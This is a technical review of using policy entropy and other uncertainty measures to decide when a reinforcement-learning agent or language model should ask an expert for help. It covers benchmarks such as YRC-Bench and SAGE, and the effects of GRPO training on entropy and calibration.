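|---|---|---|
| Environment | Test version | Training version |
| Expert | Expert | Fully trained novice |
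| Novice | Fully trained novice | Less trained novice |

One way to choose the threshold is to record the less trained novice's scores, try a threshold at every tenth percentile, and keep the one with the highest average reward. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best result came from a method tuned this way. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead made little difference, except in the games Bossfight and CoinRun.

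The rehearsal could still work poorly for entropy, because longer training usually lowers a policy's entropy. If the threshold is set on the less trained novice and kept at the same number of nats, the fully trained novice may rarely exceed it. The rehearsal also tests requests from an agent that lacks practice, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal may have had plenty of practice.

### Entropy among the 23 methods

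No method had the best score in more than three of the 19 environments. This is weak evidence about which method is best. If all 23 methods were equally good and luck determined the winner in each environment, we would expect about one method to win three or more times. Random asking, with its probability tuned in the rehearsal, again did surprisingly well, beating more complicated methods in several environments.

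Danesh and colleagues group entropy with four other scores based on the novice's outputs: the highest logit, the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and an energy score that combines all the logits. In three environments, simple triggers came close to the upper bound set by a trigger trained on the test version:

- In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the highest logit matched the upper bound.
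- In LavaGap, where a wrong step into lava is fatal, the gap between the top two probabilities came close, as did Deep SVDD.
- In Climber, a game of climbing upward, the output-based scores were statistically level with the upper bound.

Of the three results, only the Climber one concerns entropy's whole group of scores, and none shows that entropy works better than the other scores. Similarly, in the CoinRun study, the choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

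The output-based scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in the video games and robot-arm tasks. That count is best treated as preliminary because it comes from the first version of the study, which the published paper, *YRC-Bench* (2025), supersedes. Danesh and colleagues also used Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings, without further tuning.

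The description of the method contains a more serious ambiguity. The main text treats observations far from the centre as unfamiliar, as expected, but in the appendix the agent asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code does this, the agent using Deep SVDD asked for help in the most familiar states. This may only be a slip in the text, but it is another reason not to conclude that entropy beats Deep SVDD in general.

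### Why raw observations made better triggers

Danesh and colleagues also used PPO to train triggers with different inputs on the test environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities.

The novice's features are a function of the observation, so any trigger computed from the features could in principle be computed from the observation. The reverse isn't true if the features leave out information. For example, if the office robot's features don't include floor colour, a trigger that uses the camera image can still learn to hand control to the expert on the red floors by the staircase, but one that uses only the features can't.

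The choice of input to the trigger matters most when the novice fails because it ignores something important. It mattered less in the small grid tasks, probably because the observations were already simple and the novice's features retained most of what was relevant. A disadvantage of using a raw image is that the trigger has to learn from scratch what matters in it.

How a trigger uses its input can be as important as the input. In a robot-arm task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest test-trained trigger scored 0.83 using only the novice's action probabilities, while the best threshold on an output-based score reached 0.73. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the thresholds did not use. For example, a learned trigger can respond differently depending on which action the novice gives a probability of 0.9, even when the entropy is the same.

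This comparison gives the learned trigger a large advantage, because it was trained with the expert in the test environment. Still, using a richer class of triggers brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments, far more often than choosing better thresholds did. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the simple form of the rules is the main limitation.

### What the two studies disagree about

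Both studies found that random asking is hard to beat, but they rank entropy and Deep SVDD differently.

| | Moved coin | YRC-Bench, first version |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The coin's position | Difficulty, size, or object shapes and colours |
| Threshold | Compared over a range of request rates | Chosen in a rehearsal |
| Cost of help | None | A charge for each step |
| Action-based scores and Deep SVDD | Deep SVDD better | Action-based scores better in 10 of 19 |

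The type of shift probably explains part of the difference. Harder levels can leave the novice unsure how to get past an obstacle, so its entropy may rise where help is useful. When only the coin's position changes, the novice can still handle every obstacle, so its entropy is unlikely to rise before it passes the coin.

Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores are enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour and not the appearance of the environment. Their robot-arm results don't fit this explanation well. The test objects had new colours and shapes, yet the output-based scores had one of their clearest advantages over Deep SVDD. Perhaps many of these changes were harmless, so a detector of unusual images would hand over control unnecessarily, as with the office robot's orange walls.

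The harm from asking for help late depends on whether the mistake can be undone. Suppose the office robot turns the wrong way at the junction, asks the expert for help two steps later, and then needs five more steps to reach the dock. Its return from the start is 0.6, compared with 6.2 if it had asked at the junction and taken the three-step route. The late request is still far better than driving into the wall indefinitely. At the ledge, a fall can't be undone, so a request afterward would be too late.

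Neither study shows how much it would help to leave the expert in control for longer. In both, the agent decides at every step who should act, so an entropy trigger ends the handover as soon as the novice's entropy drops below the threshold. YRC explicitly includes the decision to take control back, but low entropy is not evidence that the danger has passed.

Suppose the novice can get past an obstacle only if the expert controls three particular steps in a row. If the novice asks for help at random on 20% of steps, the chance that it asks on all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each request instead gives the expert a block of three steps, and the expert still controls 20% of all steps, the chance that a block starts on the first of those three steps is 6.7%. The same amount of expert time is about eight times as likely to help, without any improvement in the uncertainty score. But with longer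 blocks, the expert may stay in control after the novice could have continued alone.

### Entropy triggers in other systems

In shared control, a person and a machine operate one system together. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, give the example of a car that can stop its driver from changing lanes. The machine has no access to its partner's policy, but it can query an oracle (the paper's term for a source of advice) about what to do next. Avraham and Mirsky tested their methods on small abstract systems and a simulated lunar lander.

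Their entropy rule estimates how much an answer would reduce the machine's uncertainty about its next action:

IG = H(s) − H(s | answer).

The machine queries the expert when this information gain exceeds a threshold. Because the entropy after an answer can't be negative, the gain can't exceed the current entropy H(s). A machine that gives the wrong action a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01 therefore has an expected gain of at most 0.06 nats and is unlikely to query the expert.

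Avraham and Mirsky warn that the entropy rule reinforces the mistake when the agent is confident in a wrong action, and report seeing this in their experiments. The agent's own network also estimates what the oracle will answer, so false confidence can distort both parts of the calculation. Avraham and Mirsky compare the entropy rule with two others. Under the first, the agent asks when its preferred action has a low probability. The second uses Q-learning to estimate the value of asking, and it comes closest to the ask-or-act calculation because it learns from results where asking helps.

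Asking improved performance overall. A teacher who knew the whole system gave useful answers, but an adviser who knew only the partner's side could sometimes make things worse. In such cases V_E is lower than the novice's own expected return, and the novice should not ask, even at maximum entropy.

*E2HiL* (2026), in which people intervene while a physical robot learns, uses entropy to choose training samples rather than to trigger the handover. It estimates how much each sample would change the policy's entropy and leaves out those that would cause an abrupt drop or almost no change.

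*ExpSeek* (2026) gives language-model agents guidance during web searches when the entropy of a step is high. To see whether this could work, the researchers compared correct and incorrect steps and found that incorrect ones had higher entropy on the whole. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.20 for intermediate steps and 0.38 for final answers.

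This statistic limits the difference between the share of wrong steps a trigger catches and the share of correct steps it flags by mistake. If the statistic is 0.20, for example, a threshold might catch 50% of wrong intermediate steps while flagging 30% of correct ones. If a quarter of all steps were wrong, 36% of the requests to the expert would concern a wrong step, compared with 25% if requests were made at random. If the statistic is 0.38, a threshold that flagged 30% of correct final answers could catch up to 68% of wrong ones. In that case, if a quarter of final answers were wrong, up to 43% of the requests would concern a wrong answer.

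## Asking a teacher during training when entropy is high

An agent that is still learning can also ask a teacher for help when its entropy is high. The teacher, which may be a person, a program or a large model, suggests an action, and the agent learns from the result. Entropy doesn't need to be as reliable here as in a safety trigger for a trained agent.

An untrained policy is close to uniform and has not yet learned anything about the task, so high entropy at the start of training does indicate that the agent needs help. As training lowers the entropy, the agent asks less often, and nobody has to schedule the decrease. When two actions are equally good, the agent may ask needlessly, but with a competent teacher this only wastes a call. If the agent fails to ask when it should, later rewards can still correct the policy, and in a simulator a crash only ends the episode.

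### How SAGE works

SAGE (Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy), a method by Bonetta and colleagues, trains a small PPO policy with help from a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. At each training step, SAGE compares the policy's normalised entropy with a threshold ν. If the entropy is below ν, the agent samples an action from its own policy. If it is above ν, SAGE queries the vision-language model for the best action, and the agent takes the action it suggests. SAGE also caches the model's advice and can reuse it without a new call.

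With four actions, a threshold of ν = 0.75 corresponds to an entropy of 1.04 nats. The office robot with action probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a normalised entropy of 0.68, so it would act alone at this threshold but ask the teacher at ν = 0.25.

PPO then learns only from the actions the agent chose itself. PPO assumes its data come from roughly the current policy, and a teacher's actions don't. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.1 and the teacher always chooses it, the action appears in the data ten times as often as it would under the policy. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, cite this bias as a reason to avoid methods like PPO. They train their simulated car with a method that can learn from actions whoever chose them.

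SAGE instead trains the policy to imitate the teacher's actions. An extra term in the objective raises the probability of each action the teacher suggested, with a weight that depends on the action's estimated advantage. If the weight has the usual exponential form, exp(Â/τ), and τ = 0.5 as in SAGE, an advantage of +0.5 gives a weight of 2.7 and an advantage of −0.5 gives 0.37. After training, the policy acts without the teacher.

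### Where guidance helped

Bonetta and colleagues tested SAGE on six small tasks for 100,000 steps each, with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher. They also ran a shorter test on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a different teacher. The table gives the average peak return over three runs. The programmed teacher follows hand-written rules for the task.

| Task | PPO alone | Vision-language model alone | SAGE | SAGE, programmed teacher | Steps with a call to the model |
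|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 26.9% |

The clearest success is CardMaze, where the agent has to pick the right card several times in a row and any mistake resets its progress. Neither PPO nor the vision-language model could solve the task alone, but SAGE solved it in every run. A teacher that is right 70% of the time gets five cards in a row right only 17% of the time. An agent that copies the teacher's most common answer to each picture could be right every time, which may be how the agent outperformed its teacher.

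If so, the rewards contributed little. DAgger, an older method that learns by imitation alone, reached 0.993 on CardMaze, but it asked the teacher at all 25,000 training steps, while SAGE asked about 13,250 times.

Elsewhere, the gains over PPO were small or absent. On GoToDoor, the improvement of 0.016 was about one standard deviation between runs. On FrozenLake, the standard deviation was larger than SAGE's average return. On Fetch, the vision-language model did better when it played the game itself.

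PPO had already solved LavaGap, and the guidance made its performance worse. With another model, Gemma3-27B, as the teacher, the return fell to zero, as it did with a teacher that suggested random actions. An unnecessary question therefore wastes money, and a bad answer can also lower the agent's return.

How well a model plays doesn't predict how well it teaches. In EZPoints, a game of building a formula that equals 12 from two cards, Gemma scored −3.4 and Qwen scored 0.175. But SAGE scored the maximum of 10 with Gemma's advice and zero with Qwen's.

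The best evidence for guidance is a longer test with the programmed teacher. After 5 million steps, PPO alone was at or near zero on FrozenLake, EZPoints and CardMaze, while the guided agent was at or near the maximum on all three. An agent that explores these games at random almost never gets a reward, so more training doesn't help it much. The table shows a lower score of 0.663 for the same teacher on CardMaze, probably because one of the three short runs failed.

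The last column of the table counts only new calls to the teacher. It excludes advice reused from the cache, so the teacher may have chosen the action on a larger share of steps than the column shows.

### The threshold and the ablations

On CardMaze, SAGE worked well with a threshold ν between about 0.05 and 0.45. At ν = 0 the agent asks whenever it is not completely certain, so PPO has hardly any actions to learn from. At ν = 1 it never asks. Bonetta and colleagues used 0.25 for CardMaze and ALFWorld, and 0.75 for the other five tasks, which is above the range that worked well on CardMaze. Normalising the entropy therefore didn't make one threshold work for all tasks, and a user may need several training runs, each with its own calls to the teacher, to find a good one.

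They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without imitation, the return was zero on CardMaze and even on LavaGap, which PPO solves without any help. Even the programmed teacher barely helped. This is probably because PPO ignores the teacher's action in states where the agent asks, so without imitation the agent doesn't learn what to do there. Its entropy then stays high, it keeps asking, and it has learned very little by the time the teacher is removed.

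Removing only the advantage weights made no consistent difference. The return went from 1.000 to 0.977 on CardMaze and from 0.103 to 0.180 on FrozenLake, and all six differences were within the variation between runs. The weights are the part of SAGE meant to filter out bad advice, so these experiments don't show that the filter works.

### How imitation can silence the agent's questions

Imitation raises the probability of whatever the teacher suggests, which lowers entropy even when the suggestion is wrong. The agent then stops asking in a state where it still makes mistakes.

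Suppose the office robot starts with four equally likely actions at a junction. The dock is to the left, but the teacher misreads the picture and always suggests right. If the other three actions stay equally likely, the normalised entropy drops below 0.75 once the probability of turning right reaches about 0.65, and the robot stops asking the teacher. It still turns left on about one visit in eight, so it has a fair chance of finding the dock during PPO training.

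With a threshold of ν = 0.25, the robot keeps asking until its probability of turning right reaches about 0.93, and then turns left on only one visit in forty. Lowering the threshold lets the robot get more help from a good teacher, but it also makes the robot learn a bad teacher's mistake more deeply.

The lower threshold can also hinder a correction. To switch gradually from right to left, the policy must pass through a point where both actions are equally likely. Neither action's probability can then exceed 0.5, so the normalised entropy is at least 0.5. With ν = 0.25, the robot asks again at that point and the teacher (or the cache) again suggests right, whereas with ν = 0.75 the policy can pass that point without the robot asking.

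Exponential advantage weights would slow this process but not reverse it. Because they are never negative, they would still push the policy toward bad advice, though less strongly than toward good advice.

SAGE's run on EZPoints with Qwen looks like an example. The number of calls levelled off almost immediately, although the return stayed at zero. The cache could also explain the levelling off, since the game has few different pictures. In either case, asking fewer questions didn't mean that the agent had learned the task. Anyone using such a method should regularly test the policy without its teacher and treat a drop in questions without a rise in return as a warning.

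### Human feedback in contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit task, the agent sees some information, called the context, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action only. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) turned labelled datasets into such tasks. The agent proposes a label and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

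When the policy's entropy exceeds a threshold λ, the agent asks a simulated expert who is right with probability q. The expert either chooses the action or subtracts a penalty from the reward if the agent's choice wasn't among the recommended ones. With either kind of feedback, the agent had lower regret than two baseline methods and asked the expert on fewer than 30% of training steps.

That comparison favors the method, because Seraj and colleagues tried five thresholds per dataset, then reported the best one and also chose the best level of expert accuracy. For the Bibtex dataset, the thresholds ran from 2.5 to 9. Bibtex has 159 labels, so the entropy can't exceed log 159, or 5.07 nats. If the thresholds are in nats, the agent never asks the expert at the two highest values, 6.5 and 9.

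More accurate experts didn't reliably improve results. For PPO on the Delicious dataset, with the expert choosing the actions, average cumulative regret was 111 when the expert was right 20% of the time and 175 when it was right 60% of the time. But for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, on the Media Mill dataset, average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.63 as the expert's accuracy rose from 30% to 90%.

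Seraj and colleagues suggest that an accurate expert leaves the agent no room to explore, while a poor one makes it try more actions. Training on the expert's actions as if they were the agent's own may also hinder learning. If the expert is always right, every recommended action earns a reward of 1, so the value function learns to predict 1 and the advantages shrink to zero. PPO then learns little about how the agent should act without the expert.

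Their theory doesn't settle whether entropy picks good moments to ask. For T rounds, with p the share of rounds in which the agent asks and |A| the number of actions, they give a regret bound of the order of

√((1−p)·T·|A|·log T) + p·T·(1−q)/(1−q+log T).

The bound depends on how often the agent asks but not on when, so an agent that asked at random in the same share of rounds would have the same bound. The second term shrinks as the expert gets more accurate, but this did not happen in several of the experiments.

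### Asking when value estimates disagree

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use disagreement between value estimates instead of entropy. Their network has several output heads, which share the earlier layers but estimate the action values separately. The uncertainty in a state is the variance of these estimates across heads, averaged over the actions:

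μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ Var(Q₁(s,a), …, Q_h(s,a)).

Trained heads, like the value ensembles described earlier, should agree at a junction with two equally good routes, so the agent has no reason to ask the teacher there.

The agent also follows the teacher's advice and learns from the reward, as it would from an action of its own, rather than imitating the teacher. If the teacher sends the office robot the wrong way, the low return reduces the estimated value of that turn. Bad advice can still waste time, but it doesn't directly make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

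Da Silva and colleagues compared this method with no advice, advice at random times, and importance-based advice, which is given in states where the teacher's values for the best and worst actions differ most. In a small grid world with up to 700 steps of advice, their method did better than random advice and tied with importance-based advice, while using less advice than either. In Pong it had the highest average total reward and again did not use all the advice available, though the plots show only 60% confidence intervals.

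Timing may not explain the whole advantage of uncertainty-based advice over random advice. In the grid world, the teacher took over when uncertainty was high and kept control until the end of the episode. If random advice came one step at a time, the agent would rarely have followed the teacher all the way to the goal.

Value disagreement can also fall too early. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) argue that a student that has settled on a poor policy won't ask a late-arriving teacher for advice, because its uncertainty is already low. They propose random network distillation trained only on states where the student has received advice, so that learning alone can't stop it from asking. This helps when the teacher arrives late, but it doesn't protect against bad advice, which makes a state familiar as quickly as good advice does.

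### Comparisons with the same number of questions

To show that high entropy marks useful moments to ask, an experiment has to compare it with other ways of choosing when to ask the same number of questions. The obvious alternatives are to ask at random and to ask at every step from the beginning until the budget runs out. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the second works very well with small budgets, because early data have more influence on what a deep network learns.

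Ilhan and colleagues compared early and random advice with a trigger based on the variance of a noisy network's value estimates. Each student could ask up to 50,000 times in 1.5 million steps. In a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, the final scores were 23.7 for early advice, 21.7 for the uncertainty trigger, 16.0 for random advice and 11.3 for no advice. In Breakout, random advice and the uncertainty trigger both scored about 87, early advice 60 and no advice 54. The uncertainty trigger avoided the worst result in both games but was never clearly ahead of the best simple schedule.

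*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) uses a stricter test. The agent predicts how much a language model's answer would improve its return, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result exceeds the cost of a call. This approximates whether a request is worth its cost, which entropy does not measure.

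In a task of walking to an object, this agent called the teacher about 75 times over 60 episodes and had a return of 0.122, against 0.093 for an agent that never asked. An agent that asked based on uncertainty alone, in the style of *When to ASK* (2026), made 557 calls and had a return of 0.087, slightly below the agent that never asked.

Shihab and colleagues then compared their agent with random asking and early asking at the same number of calls, on two tasks and with two sizes of language model. Their agent did significantly better than random asking in only one of the four combinations, where it led by 0.019 ± 0.018, and did not significantly outperform early asking in any. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from asking a small number of questions rather than from asking them in the right states.

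None of these experiments compares questions triggered by policy entropy with the same number of random, early or ensemble-triggered questions. Nuttall (2022) observed that researchers had done little to compare even the established uncertainty estimates as triggers for advice. His own comparison covers ensembles, dropout and networks that predict their own variance.

SAGE's results leave the same question open. Its random-teacher test changed the advice but not when the agent asked for it. In most of its tasks, the agent made more than half of its calls well before the middle of training, so asking early could explain much of the gain. CardMaze would be a good task for testing this, because the agent kept asking throughout training. If the agent also reached a return of 1.000 when its 13,250 calls were made at the very start or at random times, entropy would have contributed only a limit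 on the number of calls.

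## Language models trained with PPO-style reinforcement learning

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from those probabilities. It is therefore a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, and whose actions are tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest possible entropy is 11.5 nats, but the entropy is usually much lower because only a few tokens are plausible. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the reward comes at the end of the response, when a program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests.

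Many researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for this training. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no value function. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that advantage. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

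### Token, answer and semantic entropy

Next-token entropy is the policy entropy in one state. Adding up these entropies along an answer, and averaging over the answers the model might write, gives the entropy of the whole answer. Training reports usually divide by the number of tokens and average over many prompts. Semantic entropy instead groups answers by meaning:

H_sem = −Σ C_k log C_k,

where C_k is the probability that the answer has meaning k. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, note that token entropy often overestimates uncertainty when answers differ only in wording.

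Suppose someone asks three models for the capital of Australia, and each word is one token. The first model is equally likely to write "Canberra is the capital", "The capital is Canberra", "It is called Canberra" or "Australia's capital is Canberra". The second writes "The capital is Canberra" half the time and "The capital is Sydney" the other half. The third always writes "The capital is Sydney".

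| Model | Entropy of the whole answer (nats) | Average per token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wordings of Canberra | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Canberra or Sydney | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has the highest token entropy, even though its four wordings all mean the same thing. They are duplicate actions, like the office robot's four commands for turning left, and semantic entropy counts them as one. To estimate semantic entropy, a user has to sample several answers and decide which ones mean the same thing. In maths, comparing the final numbers can be enough, but free text usually requires a second model. None of the three measures detects the third model's error.

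Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide high uncertainty at an important token. If a 200-token solution depends on one token with an entropy of 0.69 nats and the other tokens are nearly certain, the average is only 0.003 nats.

### Falling entropy and rising scores

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, the source of the covariance relation, Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on maths and code. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Training included no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Entropy fell sharply toward zero while test scores rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

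They found that a simple curve fitted the results:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is the test score, H is the average token entropy on training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.33 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.48 at 0.2 nats and 0.50 at zero. The last value, b − a, is the highest score the curve allows, so a model that has used up its entropy has nothing left to gain.

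For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9% in maths and 1.2% in code. The curve stayed the same when they replaced GRPO with either of two other algorithms, and the constants changed smoothly with model size. However, the formula takes entropy as its input, so predicting a later score requires knowing or assuming the later entropy. The good fit also does not show that falling entropy causes the improvement, because two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will often fit a smooth curve with two free constants.

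The relation also doesn't show which answers are right. In the example above, a model at the end of the curve has zero entropy everywhere and a score of 0.50, so half its answers are wrong, and entropy can't distinguish them from the right ones.

Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern may not be universal, and later work supports this by showing that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy fell below its starting level and shrank whenever it rose above that level. Entropy dipped early in training, then recovered and stayed near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus. Li and colleagues, whose reward term also kept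 entropy stable, report scores about 20% higher than GRPO's on average across seven benchmarks.

Jin and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied widely across seven benchmarks. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, meaning that lower entropy tended to come with higher accuracy, but +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. On five sets of maths problems it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42, even though the training data were all maths. These results come from a single model, but they are enough to rule out entropy as a general substitute for measuring performance.

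Their experiment with smaller training sets is the most relevant to uncertainty. A model trained on about 17,000 problems finished with an entropy of 0.118 nats and an average accuracy of 44.1% on the maths benchmarks. A model trained on 616 of those problems finished with 0.024 nats and 45.1%. If entropy measured a lack of knowledge, the model trained on less than 4% of the data should have had higher entropy, but its entropy was about a fifth as high. That model was probably trained on each problem many more times, which would push its probabilities further toward single tokens.

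### Confidence before and after training

Neither PPO's objective nor a reward for right answers trains a model to match its probabilities to its chance of being right. Even if the model's highest-probability answer has only a 60% chance of being right, always giving that answer earns the most reward on average, so training pushes the entropy toward zero.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that further training with human feedback made the match much worse. This is an early example of training harming calibration, but it did not test training on checkable answers.

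Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how GRPO training changed Qwen3-8B's confidence on AIME 2024, using eight answers per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Confidence here is probably an average over tokens or a confidence score the model generates, because the product of all the token probabilities would be much lower for a long answer. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of less than 0.01.

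They also measured overconfidence, using a variant of expected calibration error (ECE). ECE sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Their variant counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 before this training to 0.362 after it, so the training made an already badly overconfident model moderately worse.

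Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that, without an entropy bonus, any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on one correct answer, but a policy that divides its probability among several correct wordings is just as accurate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) claims more cautiously that maximising reward can lead to policies that put much of their probability on single outputs. Ma and colleagues argue more convincingly that, because a network's logits change continuously with its input, near-certainty on a training problem carries over to problems that look almost the same but may have a different answer.

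Overconfidence would matter less if wrong answers still had lower probabilities than right ones. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher values. GRPO raised the values of both groups and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy coefficient, which rewards low entropy, strengthened both effects, and a positive one weakened them. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model had become worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

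Training can shrink the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers without lowering the AUROC. Suppose the averages are −0.3 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If training moves the averages to −0.05 and −0.10 and shrinks both standard deviations to 0.05, the gap is a quarter of its former size but the AUROC is still 0.76.

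There is also reason to expect training to preserve some of the ranking. Cui and colleagues grouped prompts by difficulty and found that the covariance between probability and advantage was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. Under the covariance rule, entropy should therefore fall faster on easy prompts, leaving more of it on hard prompts, where mistakes are common. None of these results compares the AUROC of token entropy before and after training, which would be the direct test. They show that confidence rises too far, but not how much of its ability to detect errors is lost.

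### Training a model to report its confidence

A developer can train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of relying on token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) observes that a reward for right answers doesn't penalise guessing, and that ordinary training with such a reward harms calibration. Its method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q after its reasoning and subtracts a Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.38 for stating 0.98. The model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

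*Beyond Binary Rewards* presents RLCR as improving accuracy and calibration together, but Ma and colleagues found a trade-off. On AIME 2024, RLCR and a similar method had much lower calibration error than GRPO but also lower accuracy. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. Making right answers more likely raises average confidence, because right answers tend to have higher confidence, but correcting an overconfident model requires lowering its average confidence.

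They reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward changes only its own tokens. They also reduce noise in the confidence reward by using accuracy across several answers to the same problem. If five of eight answers are right, for example, the model can learn to state a confidence near 0.625. Across five maths benchmarks, this method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy was about as high as with GRPO.

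A better-calibrated model may still give users poor warning of wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three training methods, including RLCR and the method of Ma and colleagues. All three improved calibration during training, but AUROC fell. This was partly because the models had low entropy at the confidence token, so they sampled few different values for each question and had little chance to learn which was best. An extra round of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised that entropy, doubled the number of values sampled, and improved both calibration and AUROC.

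*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct to answer questions about several linked facts. On one part of the test set, one of its reward schemes cut the ECE from 0.467 to 0.070 but raised the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.63. The model's average confidence had become realistic, but the model was still not much better than chance at picking out its own mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give a confidence before and after reasoning, warns that improving only one of the two measures can worsen the other.

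### Rewarding low entropy

If models become more certain as they improve, it is tempting to reward certainty and do without an answer key. The covariance rule shows what this does. Suppose the reward for an action is its own log-probability. A natural-gradient step then gives

π_new(a) ∝ π(a)^(1+η), with ΔH ≈ −η Var(log π).

The variance can't be negative, so entropy falls until one action has all the probability or the remaining actions are equally likely. The update raises the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong.

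For example, a model might choose between two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After 17 updates with η = 0.1, the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.89. If the preferred answer is right on 70% of problems, accuracy rises from 54% to 65% without any new information. If it is right on only 30%, accuracy falls from 46% to 35%.

*No Free Lunch* tested three rewards of this kind on Qwen base models, using 7,500 maths problems. Scores generally rose for about 20 steps, then fell, sometimes below their starting point. The paper's breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on a 500-problem test shows where the early gain came from. It covers 495 or 496 answers at each step.

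| Training step | Right, in the required format | Right, wrong format | All right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present its answers properly but solved no more problems. By step 40, it was solving fewer. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at that point, but its own breakdown adds up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong ones.)

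The paper suggests that the decline is related to words such as "but" and "wait", which often have high entropy and mark the points where a model reconsiders. In Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the frequency of such words fell from 0.007 to 0.003 over the first 40 steps. This fits the idea that the model had begun to commit too early, but the drop could also be a by-product of shorter answers. The frequency also fell in Qwen3-4B, from 0.053 to 0.042.

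Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a lot of maths, kept improving, as the two-answer example predicts for a model whose preferred answer is usually right.

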